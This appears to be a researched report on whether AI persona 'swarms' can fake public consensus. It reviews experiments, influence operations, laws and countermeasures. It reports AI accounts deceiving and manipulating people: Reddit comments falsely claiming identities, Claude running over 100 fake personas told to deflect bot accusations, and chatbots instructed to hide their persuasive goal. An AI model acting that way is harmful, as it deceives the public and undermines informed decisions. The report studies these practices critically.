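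The gap between AI and human replies is probably real but smaller than it looks. The AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes hasty replies. A fairer comparison in the same summary ranks the personalized replies above 98% of the forum's experienced debaters. A bigger problem is that the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped posts that had since disappeared. If people who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the AI success rate is too high, unless the human baseline left out the same kind of post. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. That is still well above the human rate of 3%, although the two figures don't count comments in the same way.

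A delta also tends to overstate how much a poster's mind has changed. Posters chose a forum dedicated to changing views, and they can award a delta for one good point while keeping most of their original opinion. No one checked what the posters thought a week later.

The test varied the quality of a single argument, so it provides little evidence about conformity, although it is often cited as proof that AI swarms work. *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the AI comments and found that they were spread over 1,515 threads. Nearly every poster therefore received one AI comment, rather than several that agreed with each other. The forum also requires every direct reply to challenge the post, so a poster faces several opponents whether or not one of them is an AI.

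The comments seldom invoked a majority. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 15.5% appealed to what a broader social group believes or expects, while 74.8% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. In 43% of the comments, the account falsely claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. This is closer to what a swarm would do, because an invented witness adds evidence that the argument alone doesn't contain. The Zurich team didn't try using several invented witnesses together, which would add more evidence.

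The team reported that no user had said they suspected AI of writing the comments. But the forum's rules discourage members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, so some may have suspected it without saying so. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers dropped their plans to publish. It will now be much harder to get permission to test several hidden accounts on a real platform.

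### Awards from bots and apparent people

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of influence in a later experiment on Reddit: whether encouragement from a bot affects people differently from encouragement from a person. The researchers gave small awards to fairly inexperienced users for their posts and comments. The experiment ran from April 2025 to January 2026 in 12 forums on everyday topics such as personal finance and books.

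Researchers randomly assigned the 2,442 users to nine groups of about 270. One group received nothing. Each user in the other eight received an award worth one dollar and a short message, either from an account that introduced itself as a bot ("beep boop") or from one that seemed to belong to a person. Software operated both kinds of account. The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery.

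In the 12 hours after the awards, none of the eight groups that received one wrote significantly more than the group without an award. People who had won a bot's lottery wrote less (p = 0.009 for total length) and less cheerfully. People praised for moral integrity by an apparent human received more votes on what they wrote next (p = 0.048). Users were more likely to send a thank-you message to an apparent human than to a bot, so they had noticed the difference.

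Only the null result deserves much weight. Comparing eight kinds of award with no award on nine measures of activity, content and impact gives 72 comparisons. Three or four of these should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and Oda and colleagues report four. They had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but gave uncorrected p-values, and they acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears under stricter tests. They also caution that activity on Reddit comes in bursts, which could hide a small effect, and note that an earlier, larger experiment with anonymous awards found a benefit.

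This result is evidence against the idea that any friendly signal from a fake account can steer people. The experiment didn't test synthetic consensus, because each user heard from only one account, which expressed no opinion. A false up-vote on a news site had a measurable effect in 2013, but it changed how later readers judged a comment, whereas an award is meant to get the writer to do more work.

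After six months, Reddit had quietly hidden the posts of two of Oda and colleagues' supposedly human accounts. The researchers had also considered adding a public comment to each award but dropped the idea because GPT-4 kept producing generic, repetitive comments. The Zurich team got convincing comments from similar models by drafting 16 and keeping one. Newer models surely do better, but running a persona takes more than access to a model, which matters for the swarm warning.

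### An appeal to what others believe

The strongest evidence against the fear of conformity comes from a large British study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues and randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The "norms" instruction told the model to show that other people agreed, especially people similar or important to the user. It asked the model to establish that the user belonged to a community, give examples of how others there saw the issue, quote figures on local support where possible, and emphasize growing momentum.

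The studies compared the norms instruction, which told the model to stress agreement, with one that simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Across all the studies, the norms instruction was 0.04 percentage points more persuasive, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. An instruction to supply facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than the simple instruction (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The simple instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation, and the norms instruction moved them about as far.

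In the last of the three studies, which used the newest models, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive.

| Instruction (third study) | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the simple instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 points |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 points |
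| Free choice of strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 points |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 points |
| Simple | 4.3 | |

The models made nearly as many claims under the norms instruction as under the debate instruction but were about two points less persuasive, probably because claims about who agrees persuade people less than claims about the issue itself. The −0.9 may overstate the harm, since the norms instruction did slightly better than the simple one in the earlier studies. But those differences were never larger than chance could explain, and nothing in the data suggests that the norms instruction helps.

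The instruction may have failed partly because the researchers had chosen many issues on which the public was divided, where a model had no large majority to cite truthfully. It could exaggerate the support or speak vaguely of momentum, but a British adult who follows the news might doubt either. The instruction might have worked better on a question where nine in ten people agree, as in the letters about late tax payments.

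### Citing a majority and seeming to meet one

A defender of the swarm warning can reply that these conversations never put anyone in front of a majority. A single chatbot told the user that other people agreed, and no neighbours appeared to confirm it. The consent form had mentioned that the partner might be an AI model. Users then gave their opinions on a private survey page, where they had nobody to please. This design can test whether a report of agreement works as information, but it leaves out almost all normative influence.

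The 2010 Facebook experiment supports this reply, because showing people the count of voters without pictures of friends made no detectable difference to turnout. The personas in a swarm are strangers, so the lasting identities that are part of the definition of a swarm matter more than the number of accounts. A persona that has spent a year helping people in a gardening group with their tomatoes may have some of a friend's influence, and running the account for that long costs an operator little.

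The group chats in the studies by Song's team and by Lee and Lee come closer to a real meeting, but their results were mixed, and all the participants knew that the agents were machines. People who thought the agents were human would probably feel more pressure, as those who faced the human group did in the Moscow study of moral dilemmas.

Most people on social networks read far more than they write. Someone who only reads has as little reason to fear disapproval as someone filling in a survey, so posts from a swarm of AI accounts mainly give such readers information and argument. These posts also lack the persuasive advantage of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 6 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with it.

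Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to chatbot persuasion outside the laboratory may be that few people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot in their spare time. Their participants were paid, and spent nine minutes on average in conversation. A swarm of fake accounts doesn't need anyone to start a conversation, because it posts where people are already reading.

An experiment could settle much of this without deceiving the public. Researchers could invite volunteers to a mock social network, tell them that some accounts might not be real, and have either one account or five make the same set of arguments. They could then record what the volunteers post publicly, what they privately believe afterwards, and how many people they think share the view. If five accounts changed only the public posts, the effect would be compliance. If they changed the private answers as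 well, the result would supply the evidence missing from the most important step in the warning.

### Operations found in 2025 and 2026

The usual baseline for reach is a 2016 operation, before LLMs, in which employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on Twitter. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI can remove the limits of cost and speed that held back a human workforce. That may be true, but the agency was also limited by its audience, largely strong Republicans who already agreed with much of what they read. Producing posts more cheaply would not by itself reach new readers.

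In April 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the LLM Claude, described the case that most resembles a swarm. A commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients with different political aims. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. The operator told the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. Anthropic found that the personas had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that none of their posts had gone viral. The operator seems not to have wanted viral posts, since the campaigns aimed for a steady presence over time. The engagement count is a poor measure of influence, because it includes everyone whose post a persona liked.

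OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 describes a clear attempt to fake public consensus. A network that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write social media posts and the comments replying to them. One target was a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that it had faced a widespread backlash. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the operations in the report had generally not gained more engagement by using AI.

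In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported on more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government, partly with AI-generated video. Some posts reached tens of thousands of views, but few real users seemed to engage with them. The researchers thought the operators might have paid to promote some posts. If so, the view counts are weak evidence of how far the posts would have spread without promotion.

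Large operations still employ many people. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement, whose notes referred to campaigns with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The warning about swarms concerns operations of this scale, but a swarm would be new because it would need only a small staff.

Another kind of operation may be aimed at machines. The "Pravda" network republishes pro-Kremlin articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues take the low traffic as a sign that the articles are meant to be collected as training text for LLMs, so that chatbots will later repeat the claims as common knowledge. How well this works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A study by Maxim Alyukov and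 colleagues later that year found that about 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation and 8% cited the network's sites, mostly on obscure questions that few reliable sources had covered. The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap, since NewsGuard asked specifically about stories the network had spread.

These reports may be too reassuring, because they cover only the operations that someone caught. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people ask of their own models, but not what an operator asks of an open model run privately. The reports' measures, views and likes, also suit ordinary propaganda better than synthetic consensus, because they show only how many people came across a post. To find out whether a false majority had influenced people, investigators would have to ask those who saw it how many others they now thought held that view, and none of these investigations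 did.

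## Laws and design measures against invented agreement

Several of the main laws in the European Union and the United States forbid practices that often accompany invented agreement, such as hiding that a speaker is a machine or making up a satisfied customer, but none forbids invented agreement by name. Whether an operator breaks these laws can depend on details that make little difference to the person being pressured.

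### The EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in application since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which an authority must prove:

- Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
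- The techniques had the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided differently.
- The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

An invented crowd could easily meet the second condition. The law firm Freshfields summarizes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone planned the deception. The ban also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, a case that doesn't fit well with Fogg's definition of persuasion.

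Harm is much harder to prove. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. A ruinous loan would count, unlike an overpriced blender. A changed vote doesn't clearly fit any of the four types. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce the ban. The Commission's AI Office also gained powers over prohibited practices on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

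Article 50 took effect on the same day and is much easier to apply, because an authority doesn't need to prove harm or an intent to deceive. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The main exception is for cases where this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and list shop chatbots and bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50 covers. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

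Under the same guidelines, AI agents should disclose the person they are acting for, as well as the fact that they are AI. This bears more directly on false crowds, because if a hundred accounts all named the same client, readers would know not to count them as a hundred opinions. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with AI.

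Article 50 also requires organizations to label AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt. A covert political operation would ignore these rules, so they mainly affect businesses that would suffer if caught breaking them.

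### Deceptive platforms, fake reviews and undeclared bots

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids them to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies to the platform, not to the people who post there, and excludes practices that EU consumer law already covers.

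The Commission used this article in its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X on 5 December 2025, which also covered two other breaches. Anyone could pay for X's blue "verified" checkmark without the company meaningfully checking who they were (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The checkmark makes an account look more like a real person's, and the operator of a swarm of fake accounts could buy it. The Commission did not publish its decision, but a US congressional committee released it (Fabbri, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, 2026).

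The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* in 2024. The rule, in force since 21 October 2024, forbids businesses to create or sell reviews and testimonials from customers who don't exist. It also forbids buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes, shares and comments. According to BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*, it must be proved that the person knew or should have known the indicators were fake, and that they can materially misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose.

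This is the closest any of these laws comes to forbidding a false count, but it does not apply to politics. It also covers only social media, so a shop page that invents the number of people "currently viewing" a product would have to fall under the general US ban on deceptive practices. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the rule. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter from December of that year, gives companies five business days to describe how they will comply.

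Since July 2019, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has forbidden using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section. A bill to amend the law, LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

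### A shop assistant made of five chatbots

Suppose an online shop sells to customers in Europe and California. Its shopping assistant is a group chat with five chatbots, each with its own name and personality. All five run on one LLM, and the shop has instructed them all to praise the same blender.

| Rule | If the chatbots have AI labels | If they pose as people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No breach without likely significant harm | Deceptive, but no breach without likely significant harm |
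| AI Act, Article 50 | No breach if the label is clear, though the guidelines also want the chatbots to disclose that they act for the shop | Breach |
| DSA, Article 25 | Probably no breach, since a shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform | Probably no breach, for the same reason |
| FTC rule on reviews | Probably no breach | Breach if they claim to be customers |
| California's bot law | No breach | Breach only if the shop also meant to deceive people about the content |

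The unlabelled chatbots are clearly illegal in Europe under the AI Act. The shop would also break the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as soon as one of the chatbots claimed to have bought the blender, because the directive always bans traders from posing as consumers. California's law is weaker than it first appears, because it might not apply if the blender is good and the chatbots describe it accurately. In that case, the shop has lied about who is speaking but perhaps not about anything else.

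The labelled chatbots break none of these rules, even though the shop uses a single instruction to create the appearance of five opinions. The best legal argument against this is that the Directive also forbids misleading omissions, and the shop hasn't told customers that all five chatbots follow the same instruction, which means their agreement is no evidence of independent opinion. An authority would have to show that this omission was likely to change what an average customer buys. The evidence for that is mixed. Song and colleagues tested two topics, and three chatbots influenced opinions more than a single chatbot did on only one of them.

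This may change under the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, which would replace the Directive. It would ban manipulative designs, including false claims that a product has almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Benton's *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (2026) reports that a separate reform would allow fines of up to 6% of turnover. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal still needs scrutiny. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text.

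### Whether AI labels reduce influence

Article 50 and California's law both rely on people responding differently once they know a machine is talking. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

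The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The label called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust, so a plain label might reduce persuasion slightly more. Among older people, the messages raised support by about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

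Most of the studies that seem to disagree did not measure whether people changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label credited an AI instead of a human. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in a sample of 3,861 people that an AI label made a news article about a policy seem less accurate and the policy less interesting. They also measured support for the policy, which the label did not change.

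Labels on live chatbots have done no better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of each group, with or without it, knew they had talked to an AI. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu and Hinrichs (2026) similarly found that labelling a chatbot with a national origin did not change its influence, even though people trusted the supposedly Chinese one less before they talked to it.

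These experiments are better evidence about informational influence than about normative influence. Each participant encountered a single message or chatbot and answered a questionnaire in private, so there was no group to stand out from. A label could matter more when five accounts appear to be five people. In the Moscow study of moral dilemmas, a human group produced far more outward compliance than an AI voice. Labeling a false crowd might therefore remove much of the social pressure while leaving the arguments as persuasive as before. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't apply to social media feeds, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post.

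### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the same AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which told it which side to argue for, how to persuade, and to conceal its goal. This cut the shift in opinion by about half, to 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have had more effect than learning the goal itself.

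A shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had a less encouraging result. People chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. When the researchers warned people in advance and marked the promoted books as "Sponsored", 55.5% still did. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 percentage points.

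The two results may differ because "Sponsored" is a familiar word that people have learned to ignore, whereas a page of secret instructions surprises them. If so, the stronger disclosure could also lose its effect once every chatbot shows one. The stakes were also different, since someone who picks a promoted novel may be quite happy with it and so have little reason to resist.

Specific warnings don't always help either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people, tested warning banners, including one that said the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, also from 2026, reports that a general warning before the conversation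 offered some protection. Warnings about persuasion can therefore work, but nobody can yet predict which ones will.

The shop with five chatbots would need a disclosure about the group, such as telling customers that all five run on the same model. Neither Song's team nor Lee and Lee tested this with their groups of chatbots, so for now it is a proposal. The nearest evidence comes from research on news articles, where readers discounted repeated sources if the connection between them was obvious.

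Disclosing the shared model would also leave out the more important fact that the shop instructed all five chatbots to recommend this blender. A customer who knew only about the shared model would still trust the chatbots too much, because she would count them as one honest source when their praise is no evidence that the blender is good. The Commission's guidelines on agents only partly address this problem, because they cover whom an agent acts for but not what it has been instructed to do.

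### Collecting answers before showing the group's

Asking people for their own answers first has the best experimental support of the design measures. In Deutsch and Gerard's study, it cut students' errors by more than half. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People liked the methods less, which may be why few products use them.

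Having people record their own answer first doesn't always stop them from following others. Players in the Yale card game did this and still sometimes changed their choice after seeing the robots' choices, though some of those changes may have been reasonable.

Collecting people's ratings before showing them the average may help the group more than the individual, because each rating is then a separate judgement and the total keeps its value as evidence. A 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues illustrates how that value can be lost. When 144 students estimated facts such as Switzerland's population density, those who saw other students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Websites could already ask for answers before showing results in film ratings or opinion polls. This would not work for an open discussion, where people come to read what others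 have written, and it would not stop a bot from submitting its own first answer.

### Finding accounts under common control

Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about swarms, favour practical mechanisms over voluntary compliance by companies. One such mechanism is to look for accounts that behave too much alike. In 2021 Diogo Pacheco and colleagues described a general method in which a program records what each account does, such as which images it posts or which hashtags it uses and in what order. The program then links accounts whose records are more similar than chance would explain, and clusters of linked accounts become candidates for investigation.

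Researchers have used such methods on real social media data, and platforms regularly remove the networks they find. This evidence shows whether the methods find accounts, but not whether removing those accounts changes what people believe. Removal may also come too late to undo the accounts' influence, as with the false download counts in Music Lab. Agents that vary their wording and timing will be harder to link to one another.

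Wrongly flagging real accounts as fake is a serious problem because most accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the real accounts. It would flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones, so about eleven out of twelve flagged accounts would be real. Looking for clusters of accounts that behave alike helps, since fifty accounts are much less likely to match by chance than one is to look odd. But activists, fan clubs and church groups also legitimately post the same message at the same time. A platform could reduce the harm from wrong flags by leaving suspicious accounts up but excluding them from its public counts.

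The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks from their services, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to take reasonable steps against them. It does not specify which method to use or how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask account holders to prove that they are people, instead of searching for machines. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". A government or another trusted organization would check that someone is a real person and give them one digital credential. Cryptography would let the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The website could limit each credential to one account, and two websites could not combine their records to find out that they have the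 same user.

The cryptography exists, and the company World already issues a credential to people who let a device scan their irises. People are willing to sign up, but that isn't evidence that the credential reduces conformity to false crowds. South Korea tried a cruder version from 2007 by requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding that it restricted free speech without clear evidence of a benefit.

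A credential also proves only that a person obtained it. That person can rent it out or let an LLM write every post. Readers trust an account more when it has a badge, so a badge that implies more than the platform checked, like X's blue checkmark, can mislead them.

Credentials would work best against operations that need thousands of accounts, because each account would need a willing person. They would help much less in a neighbourhood group or in the comments on a local news story. Asch needed only three people to produce nearly the full conformity effect, and an operator could probably rent three credentials cheaply.
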